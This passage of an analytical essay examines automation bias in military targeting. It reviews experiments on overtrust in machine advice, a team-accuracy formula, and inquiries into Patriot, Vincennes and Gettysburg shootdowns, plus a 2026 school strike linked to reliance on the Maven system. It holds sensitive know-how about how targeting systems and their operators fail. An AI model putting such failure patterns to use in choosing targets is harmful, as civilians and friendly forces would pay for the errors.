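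Autonomous weapons do not remove revenge from war either, since a vengeful commander can still send them against civilians. Software may also learn prejudice from the people who train it. If the analysts who label its training pictures mistake tools for guns more often when men in robes are holding them, the software will learn to do the same.

The largest weakness in Heller's case is that he compares measured human errors with the expected performance of future machines. Today's general-purpose models have marked ambulances and a school as military targets in researchers' tests, an error that even a tired person could avoid. The studies he collects refute the assumption that a decision is accurate merely because a human made it, but they tested only people, so they can't show that a machine would do better in the same situations. Researchers could run recognition software through the video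 scenarios used with the police cadets and count both kinds of error for the software and the cadets.

### Advice from an unreliable robot

Most militaries intend to keep people in the loop for many attacks, and those people will often see a machine's recommendation when they decide. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how people decide when the recommendation is worthless.

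Participants imagined that they were directing armed drones, and the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, and a symbol on each image marked it as showing enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians and say how confident they were. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them. They could change their answer, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes, but they didn't know that its answers were random.

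In the first experiment, 135 participants met either a life-sized robot or a projection of it. They reversed their answer 58% of the time when the robot disagreed and almost never when it agreed. In rounds with a disagreement, accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. The second experiment, conducted online with 423 people, varied how human the robot looked and behaved. Participants reversed 67% of their answers after a disagreement, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot's appearance hardly mattered, as people changed their answers 65% of the time even when a plain machine disagreed with them through a text box.

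The robot disagreed in half the rounds, so the loss over the whole task was about half as large, roughly 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second. This is still a serious loss, given that the robot's advice contained no information.

Listening to the robot was reasonable, however, given what the participants believed. They were only about 55% confident in their first answers and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. People in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Their mistake was to believe this without evidence, which an army could address by telling operators how the machine had performed in tests.

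Participants also showed signs of restraint. They were less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", and they reversed wrong answers more often than right ones. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble real military target identification and that future work should include soldiers and others with relevant expertise.

### The public and the cadets

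Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a task closer to military work to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds a supposed teammate, either an AI program or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

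Participants changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. Their reliance on the AI rose and then fell as their knowledge and experience of AI increased. People with the least had a 20% chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

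These percentages measure reliance, which is not always a bias. A participant who switched after good advice had used the AI correctly. The task was also very hard for most participants. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, when guessing would give 2.5. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice, so the results may not apply to trained observers.

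In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, they identified automation bias by counting how often people switched to a wrong answer because the AI had recommended it.

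The cadets did this in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice and the public in 9.0%. These figures understate the danger because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and practice scores. The cadets also took more account of the adviser's quality, switching nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training. Whether the adviser was human made little difference to them.

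Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that distrust of good advice was much more common than trust in bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but their totals, 1,592 for the public and 516 for the cadets, nearly match the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice, about 1,580 and 520. If they did include every such round, many of the supposed rejections were cases in which the AI agreed with a participant's correct first answer.

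The comparison between cadets and the public has weaknesses as well. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director invited completed the survey, in return for a small amount of course credit. West Point teaches its students about AI, but it also selects them, so the difference may not come from the teaching. A cadet given seven seconds and a picture is under far less pressure than an officer with a queue of targets. The study is still the best evidence so far that future officers are less easily misled than the public.

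### When the machine can only say "unknown"

Soldiers can also carry devices that identify friendly troops. A soldier points the device at someone and it sends a signal, which a friendly soldier's transponder answers. If no answer comes, the device reports "unknown", and the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder.

The chance that an "unknown" person is an enemy therefore depends on who is nearby. Imagine 100 people in an area, of whom 80 are friendly soldiers, 10 are civilians and 10 are enemies, and suppose that 5% of the transponders fail. The device will report 24 people as unknown: the 10 enemies, the 10 civilians and 4 friends. Only 42% of the unknowns are enemies, so a soldier who treated "unknown" as "hostile" would be wrong more often than right.

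In a 2009 study for the Canadian military, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested how people use such a device. Their 24 participants decided whether to shoot figures in a simulation, with and without its help. The researchers varied the reliability of the "unknown" reports but told only half of the participants how reliable they were. Those who were told adjusted their readiness to fire more appropriately. The study had too few participants to measure the benefit precisely, but it supports telling users how often the device is wrong.

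*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises the Canadian project that included this work. In its three experiments on trust, people used the device according to how much they trusted it, even when that trust did not match its real reliability. A picture that visibly degraded as the device became less reliable helped people to tell friend from foe. They also relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined the reliability information with the identification instead of showing it separately. However, such displays need an accurate reliability figure, because recognition software that overstated its reliability would make its errors more convincing.

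### Why a team can do better or worse than its members

A person and a machine who judge the same target will either agree or disagree. Let B be the probability that both are right, D the probability that they disagree, and q the share of disagreements in which the person settles on the right answer. If there are only two possible answers, and the person changes nothing when the two agree, the team's accuracy is:

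B + q·D

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person is right 80% of the time and the machine 90%, and that their errors are independent. Both are right 72% of the time, and they disagree 26% of the time. How often the final decision is right depends on how the person settles those disagreements.

| What the person does in a disagreement | Disagreements settled correctly | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
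| Always keeps their own answer | 31% | 80% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 85% |
| Always accepts the machine's answer | 69% | 90% |
| Usually recognises who is right | 85% | 94% |
| Always recognises who is right | 100% | 98% |

The team beats the machine only if the person settles more than 69% of disagreements correctly. A person who overrules the machine too readily makes the team worse than the machine alone, although still better than the person alone. With a bad machine, the danger is accepting its advice too readily. In Holbrook's first experiment, people who were right 72% of the time settled 54% of disagreements correctly when working with a robot that was right half the time. By this formula their team accuracy was about 63%, which is worse than if they had ignored the robot.

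Shared errors lower the best result a team can achieve. If the person and machine in the table were both wrong on 6% of cases instead of 2%, because the same decoy fooled both, the team could be right on at most 94%, even if it resolved every disagreement correctly. People can also pick up a machine's errors. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes three experiments in which people worked with a biased AI program on a classification task. When the researchers took the program away, people went on making its errors, and in one experiment they showed no improvement over the following trials. An operator who has spent months with a flawed targeting program may therefore be a poor replacement for it when it fails.

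An operator who can only approve or reject the targets that a machine proposes has less control than one who can change an answer. A veto lets the operator prevent false positives but not add targets that the machine missed. This arrangement suits an army whose main concern is avoiding civilian deaths.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals. But the participants in the Holbrook study, like the cadets and the public, had already chosen an answer before they saw the machine's, and many still changed it. Operators who see the machine's proposal first may be influenced even more.

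People may become worse at checking machines as the machines improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Imagine a program that makes 10 wrong proposals in every 100, of which an alert operator catches eight, leaving two wrongful attacks. An improved version makes only one wrong proposal in 100, but the operator has learned to trust it and catches one error in ten. That leaves 0.9 wrongful attacks per 100 proposals, less than half as many as before, though safety now depends almost entirely on the program's accuracy. If the unit then moves to a country where the program again makes 10 errors per 100, and the operator stays as trusting as the Patriot crews were in 2003, nine of those errors will lead to wrongful attacks.

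## Accident investigations of automated weapons

The Patriot crews of 2003 were fighting a real war with a machine they had learned to trust, so the inquiries into their accidents can be used to check the laboratory findings. Investigators of other accidents have also used radar recordings, radio logs and interviews to reconstruct what a crew and its equipment did. Most of the weapons in these cases defend against aircraft and missiles, a task that militaries automated early. None of them used software trained on images to recognise targets.

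### How the Patriot came to fire by itself

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the accidents to a decision in the 1970s to adapt the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and the computer is much more likely to mistake one object for another. The Patriot also has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch. When the Army fielded the system in 1984, it advised crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

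In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for crews to carry out each step by hand, so the Army switched Patriot to automatic mode and was pleased with the results. Hawley mentions reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, though none ended in a shootdown. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on automation in air defence. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. A technical specialist on the team that investigated the 2003 accidents later told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

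### The Tornado

The British Tornado was the second of a pair returning to an air base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, quoted in The Register (2004), the Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. This mistake was especially dangerous because the computer had put the jet in a category that the crew could attack on their own authority. Patriot batteries in Iraq had no general task of shooting down aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

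US and British officials emphasised different causes. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report records that US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder and found that the crew had fired "in perceived self-defense" and within the rules. According to the British account, the identification system had failed, but the American troops were also inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them. The Ministry's investigators also criticised the Patriot's software, because its description of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world and was broad enough to fit a jet descending towards its base. A description based on the missiles Iraq was known to have would have been much narrower.

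Central Command's explanation leaves too much out. The identification system performed very poorly throughout the war, so crews should have expected some friendly aircraft not to answer. The software defined missiles so broadly that it classified the unidentified jet as one, and the crew had few ways to check that classification. The Defense Science Board found that air-defence systems did not share their radar pictures reliably and that a battery could be "very much alone". The crew's training had also prepared them poorly for the task. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

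The main cause was therefore a machine misjudgement. A malfunction in the identification system removed one safeguard against it, and the crew's trust in the computer removed another.

### The Navy jet

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which was supposed to give people a chance to check each target again.

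Hawley describes how this precaution failed on 2 April 2003. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted to prepare to attack it, so he ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries under him were in automatic mode, which he either didn't know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker then searched for the ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to his aircraft carrier and died instantly.

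On this account, nobody decided to shoot. In Brookings' version, an operator approved the launch without examining his information, which puts more blame on one person. The Defense Science Board's short public summary gives a third version, in which the system classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. Hawley's account is the most detailed. If he is right, a false radar track, followed by a human error about which mode the batteries were in, caused the accident.

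An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and argues that the crews in both accidents did what the Army had trained them to do. He had warned the Army eleven years earlier, so he had his own reasons to blame it. But another officer could just as easily have made the same mistake under an arrangement in which "get ready" means "fire".

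The Air Force then forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and they did not fire again during the war. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so the new rule could have led to deaths if Iraq had launched more missiles. The Defense Science Board rates eight of the Patriots' nine engagements against missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

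The Board counts a third friendly-fire incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. A human pilot thus made the same kind of mistake as the Patriot's computer, in the same war and the same crowded airspace.

The Army has since taught Patriot crews to question the computer's labels. But it has not made their training much longer, and Hawley writes that similar incidents still happen in tests of new software, especially when events do not go as planned. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the official level of human control.

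### Iran Air Flight 655

The Patriot crews believed incorrect information from their computers, whereas the crew of the USS *Vincennes* had overlooked correct information from theirs fifteen years earlier.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's inquiry, had access to the ship's recorded data, which showed that the airliner climbed steadily, stayed within its commercial air corridor and transmitted a civilian code. But crew members told their captain that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, as an attacking fighter might. The captain fired two missiles, which killed everyone on the airliner.

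One sailor had also reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators thought he had probably left his equipment set to receive signals from the airport after the airliner moved away, and it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Fogarty concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. Once the crew expected an attack, they interpreted what they saw and heard as signs of one.

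People misidentified the airliner, but the ship's design made the mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, an operator had to read its altitude from a smaller display more than once and compare the numbers, in this case during a gunfight. Some later analysts also blame the numbering of radar tracks. The airliner's track number had changed during the flight, and the system had given the old number to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

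The ship's recorded data support the view that more automation might have helped, but they are weaker evidence for letting the ship fire by itself. Nobody knows what the *Vincennes* would have done in automatic mode, because that depends on the criteria its officers would have programmed. A simple warning that the aircraft was climbing would have used the same data and left the decision with the captain. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US military officer, recommended studying such a change to the large displays.

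### USS *Gettysburg*

The Aegis fleet's good record after the *Vincennes* ended in the early hours of 22 December 2024, when another Aegis cruiser, the USS *Gettysburg*, fired on two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. The cruiser was protecting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its group of ships. Its crew mistook the jets, which were returning to the carrier, for anti-ship missiles from Yemen's Houthi forces.

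According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the two people in the first jet watched the missile change course towards them and ejected before it hit, and both survived. The pilot of the second jet tried to outrun another missile, which burned out and passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The causes of the shootdown began well before the launches. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation on several equipment problems. The system that identifies friendly aircraft was failing intermittently, and the people on watch did not know it. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also become unreliable, and Air Force Times reports that it was down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had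 reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble.

People added to the confusion. The Houthis responded to an American air strike sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend against drones and missiles. The change surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, who called his superiors to object. Some messages about returning aircraft went unacknowledged. Observers on the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed, when two jets were still in the air, labelled "unknown". If that belief had been true, an unknown object flying towards the ships would very probably have been hostile, but the crew had underestimated how likely such an object was to be friendly.

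The people in charge were slow to react after the first launch. A lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed that supposed enemy missiles were showing as friendly tracks, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the battle gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes. The two launches came about a minute apart, so an order would have had to arrive within that minute to prevent the second. In Scharre's terms, the time to corrective action was too long, although people had made the decisions to fire and were in contact with each other throughout.

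Investigators held the captain responsible. They found that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Washington Examiner, *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*) and that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy relieved him of command about a month after the shootdown. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup" on the cruiser, but does not mention the faulty equipment. Readers who saw only the summary would classify the accident as pure human error, although malfunctions had deprived the crew of the information they most needed.

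A Navy officer told reporters that one of those malfunctions, a software problem affecting the identification system, was "not just a cruiser issue" but ran "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies. A shared fault like this could produce correlated failures if ships fired automatically on any object that failed to identify itself. With people making the decision, a crew that knew about the fault could allow for it, but the *Gettysburg*'s watch did not know about it.

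The accident also qualifies the argument that practice makes Aegis crews reliable, because the Navy did not protect time for practice when its ships were busy. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the carrier group. A member of the group's staff complained to investigators that a joint exercise had lasted two days and left no time to correct what went wrong.

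### The gun at Lohatla and the boat in California

The accident closest to a runaway weapon happened on 12 October 2007 at Lohatla, a South African army training ground. A twin-barrelled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun jammed during a live-fire exercise, then swung to one side and fired into the soldiers beside it, killing nine.

Journalists at first suspected the gun's computer, because an Oerlikon can take its aim from a radar and fire-control system. Soon after the accident, Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to South Africa's air-defence guns, told journalists that he doubted the fault was purely mechanical. He said he had seen such a gun go out of control several times during trials in the 1990s. In 2008 the country's defence minister announced that a military board of inquiry had blamed an undetected mechanical failure. The board's finding deserves more weight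 than Young's doubts because its members could examine the gun and question the witnesses, but they belonged to the force that owned and maintained the weapon.

Under both explanations, a malfunction became runaway behaviour, because the gun killed people before anyone could stop it. Neither explanation involves a computer choosing the soldiers as targets, so the closest parallel is the runaway machine gun. If the mechanical explanation is correct, a gun with no computer could have failed in the same way. Lohatla is therefore stronger evidence for physical safeguards, such as stops that prevent a gun from turning towards its own side, than for any claim about how well machines select targets.

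The best account of a 2025 accident involving a US Navy drone boat is DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, which quotes a spokesperson for the Navy command involved. On 23 June, a support boat was towing the uncrewed vessel out of a harbour in California when the vessel received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's operator from the water, and he declined medical attention. Reports of the accident have become more dramatic in retelling. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, an opinion article by Hehir (2026), describes a "rogue drone" that capsized a tugboat after escaping human control for three minutes, but gives no source.

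The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes it to a human participant, but the Navy's statement does not. A Reuters report republished in TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China* quotes an anonymous person with direct knowledge who blamed a combination of human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and separate autonomy software. The same person gave this explanation for a second accident, which happened some weeks later, when one drone boat stalled and another ran over it.

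It is still unclear whether human error or a malfunction caused the capsizing. The vessel was under tow when its engine started, and there is no evidence that it misjudged anything or pursued a goal of its own. The accident shows that a routine movement can be dangerous when a machine can start itself near people.

### Where the blame falls

Assigning each accident a main cause requires some judgement, because most had several. The table gives the most plausible reading of the evidence.

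| Accident | Deaths | What the equipment did | What people did | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | Tracked the airliner correctly | Reported a diving fighter and fired | Human misidentification under stress |
| Tornado, 2003 | 2 | Labelled a jet as a missile | Accepted the label | Machine misjudgement |
| Navy F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | Reported a missile that didn't exist, then fired | Readied the launchers without realising they would fire | False radar track combined with human error |
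| Lohatla, 2007 | 9 | Swung round and fired after a jam | Could not stop it in time | Malfunction, then runaway behaviour |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | 0 | Failed to identify friendly jets | Assumed the equipment worked, and fired | Human error following malfunction |
| Drone boat, 2025 | 0 | Started its engine under tow | May have sent the command | Undisclosed |

In both Patriot accidents and the *Gettysburg* case, people misunderstood the state of their own equipment. One crew trusted a label that the computer had assigned on loose criteria, an officer did not realise that his batteries would fire automatically, and a ship's watch thought a broken identification system was working. These errors arise where people and machines share a task, so they are not clear evidence for or against either. Hawley calls them "normal accidents", in Perrow's sense, and places them in a "dangerous middle ground",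 where machines still need people to step in at critical moments but leave them badly prepared to do so.

Removing the human operators would not have prevented all three accidents, although advocates of autonomy could take this as a reason to do so. It would have helped with the *Vincennes* if the software had used its own data properly. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the computer made the mistake and the crew failed to stop it. On the *Gettysburg*, a machine that fired at unidentified objects flying towards the ship would have lacked the same information as the crew, and no one would have been there to question whether the jets had really landed.

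*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines Iran Air 655 and the Patriot accidents alongside two later airliner shootdowns, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. Iran's investigators blamed the Flight 752 shootdown on an air-defence unit that had not realigned its radar after moving and had fired without permission. Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, considered that account inadequate.

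That dispute points to a weakness in most of this evidence: armed forces and governments usually investigate themselves. They control the recordings and decide what to publish. The Navy released 152 pages on the *Gettysburg* but blacked out many of the conclusions, including who received what punishment. Self-investigation doesn't always produce excuses, though. Hawley worked for an Army laboratory when he blamed the Army, and the admiral who signed off the *Gettysburg* report wrote that he himself had "failed to effectively assess the total risk".

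### Why inquiries do not give error rates

Inquiries begin after something has gone wrong, so they leave out routine operations, such as when a cruiser tracks an airliner and doesn't fire. Most near misses also go uncounted. The friendly-fire close calls of 1991 survive only as anecdotes, whereas investigators would have written hundreds of pages if a Patriot had fired during one of them.

The Patriot is a partial exception, because the Defense Science Board counted successful engagements as well as failures, so we know that two of its eleven engagements in 2003 were wrongful. Such rates can easily mislead, as a similar calculation for the *Gettysburg* shows. Air Force Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. Dividing the two wrongful launches by 200 gives 1%, which makes Aegis look about 18 times safer than the Patriot. But the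 200 figure counts Houthi attempts, not American engagements, and one attempt may have involved several missiles and several American shots, or none. It also covers many ships, whereas the two launches come from an inquiry into one.

Calculating a true error rate would require counting every friendly or civilian aircraft that a crew could have attacked but didn't. Aegis ships record what their sensors detect, as the *Vincennes* inquiry showed, so a navy could in principle make this count. It could also run the recordings through the ship's automatic mode to see which aircraft the software would have attacked. Comparing the results with the crew's decisions would test both on the same cases, which no accident inquiry can do.

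Even the Patriot's figures don't compare the machine with human operators, because no crew could have carried out those ballistic missile engagements by hand in the time available. Without automatic defence, there would often have been no defence. The three deaths in friendly aircraft have to be weighed against the unknown number of people the nine missiles might have killed.

Hawley writes that specialists in his field can predict very well what kinds of errors a badly integrated system will produce, but that their ability to predict the timing and number of those errors is "very weak". His 1992 paper, for example, identified the weaknesses that led to the Patriot accidents, but nobody could have used it to calculate that there would be two shootdowns in 30 days of war.

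## Records of strikes in which people chose the target

Researchers can compare many wrongful attacks to see which errors recur, whereas each accident inquiry examines one event. Much of this research concerns American forces in Afghanistan, who chose the targets and decided when to fire.

### What the casualty figures count

Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties for the US military for over a decade, says armed forces unintentionally kill civilians mainly through misidentification and through collateral damage, in which a force attacks what it considers a valid target and civilians happen to be nearby. The page *Larry Lewis* on the website of the research organisation CNA carries these press comments.

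In a report for CNA, Lewis (2018) attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. In another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. In a third, a helicopter crew targeted a convoy carrying women and children, thinking they were preventing an attack.

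By this figure, a machine that never misidentified anyone, but otherwise fought as American troops did, would have prevented about half of the civilian casualties. Preventing the rest would have required smaller warheads, better timing or fewer attacks near civilians.

However, "about half" is a share of casualties, not an error rate. A casualty count also gives one attack on a crowded convoy more weight than several shootings of lone farmers, and it can include only victims whom somebody recognised as civilians.

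Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, quotes Lewis as finding that drone engagements in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than engagements by crewed aircraft. The blog mentions the drone's narrow "soda straw" view and a delay that can prevent operators from aborting a strike at the last moment, but it puts more weight on how forces used the drones.

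Drone crews were among the safest people in the war, but their attacks harmed civilians more often than those of crewed aircraft. This weakens the argument that operators who are out of danger will wait for better evidence. But the two kinds of aircraft may have had different missions. If commanders sent drones after individuals in villages and crewed aircraft to defend troops in open country, the drones would have caused more harm even if their crews were equally careful.

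Soldiers also kill their own side. CNA puts fratricide at 17% of US casualties during major combat operations in Iraq in 2003. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the roughly 148 Americans who died in combat, about 24%. These percentages depend heavily on how many casualties the enemy inflicts. If an army loses 20 soldiers to its own fire and 80 to the enemy's, the fratricide share is 20%. If it loses the same 20 to its own fire but 980 to the enemy's, the share is 2%. Both campaigns were short and one-sided, so the high percentages do not prove that American troops had become more careless than in earlier wars.

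Armies can also be slow to learn from such mistakes. Lewis, quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, says that after each incident in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2009, the military investigated, changed its guidance and promised to prevent another, but the incidents continued. Engineers can correct software quickly, but that would help only in part, because the three strikes below also had causes outside any weapon.

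### How a school stayed on a target list

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The fullest account of the causes is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The missiles struck the building and its grounds, which the US military had listed as part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. The strike was therefore precise, but it failed completely to distinguish a school from a military target.

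Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name. Of these, 123 were children, none older than 13. The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war, and many parents had not yet arrived to collect their children. A teacher who survived said the second missile hit less than a minute after the first.

The Iranian authorities first put the death toll at 168. In April the local prosecutor lowered it to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. Some reports give a higher figure. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 teachers, a count that may use the original total as the number of children. The prosecutor's revised total and the Airwars count differ by only one, so the death toll is now fairly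 certain.

The site had changed long before the strike. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. A Reuters investigation, republished as The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, reports that the school could also be found online.

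A US intelligence analyst noticed as early as 2019, almost seven years before the strike, that the site had changed. The analyst recorded the changes in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, from which the military draws its targets. The people who approved the strike worked from the old entry in that database.

One reason nobody corrected the entry was that other work seemed more urgent. The New York Times (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea more than on Iran's navy. As war approached, analysts updated mobile and more threatening sites first, according to a CNN report that Aydogan summarises. This order was partly reasonable, because a missile launcher can move overnight. But a building's use can also change, and the analysts ran out of time before checking all the fixed sites.

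The target-development system alerted users when old information needed to be verified again. CNN's sources say senior commanders set these alerts aside to move quickly. "It was obviously old info," one of them said. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut most of the Pentagon's posts for preventing and investigating civilian harm. ProPublica reports that about 200 people had done this work, which included mapping where civilians were before an attack. Central Command, which conducted the strike, saw its team shrink from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the school site. Such reviews were not mandatory, and officials told Bloomberg it was unclear whether one would have raised doubts. But a reviewer who searched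 for schools near the base would have had a good chance of finding this one.

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally all help prepare such a strike. If five of these groups rely on the first group's record and look for no other evidence, they add almost no protection against an outdated entry. If each of the six instead had an independent 50% chance of noticing the error, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards".

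### Whether software shared the blame

Soon after the strike, critics suspected that AI had chosen the school. In March 2026, Semafor's sources blamed human analysts for the outdated entry and said the compound was probably a "deliberate target" from a list the US had compiled over decades. Reviewers would have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

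Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, reached a similar view. He told Military Times that it was "almost definitely a strike on the [given] coordinates", though he had no inside knowledge. Nothing published so far suggests that image-recognition software misidentified the school as a naval building.

Bloomberg reported in September that the school, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, had been entered into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets and was among those recommended for the first day. Officials said that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was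 no evidence its software was at fault.

The two accounts are compatible, since Semafor's sources explain how the wrong entry arose and Bloomberg's help to explain why nobody caught it. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff showed a form of automation bias in which people miss a problem because the machine has not flagged it. This could happen without any false output from Maven if its users wrongly believed that it was performing a check.

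CNN reported that the military's systems did contain warnings, which complicates this explanation. Perhaps senior commanders dismissed the alerts in one system while staff elsewhere took the lack of a warning in Maven as a good sign. Without the full inquiry, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether the same people did both.

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. This supports the view of Semafor's sources that AI could have helped, but the person did not say how many problems the function missed or how many false warnings it gave. Comparing two dated photographs for a new wall is also much easier than judging what a building is for. The leading model that marked the school in most of the Vals trials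 failed at the harder task.

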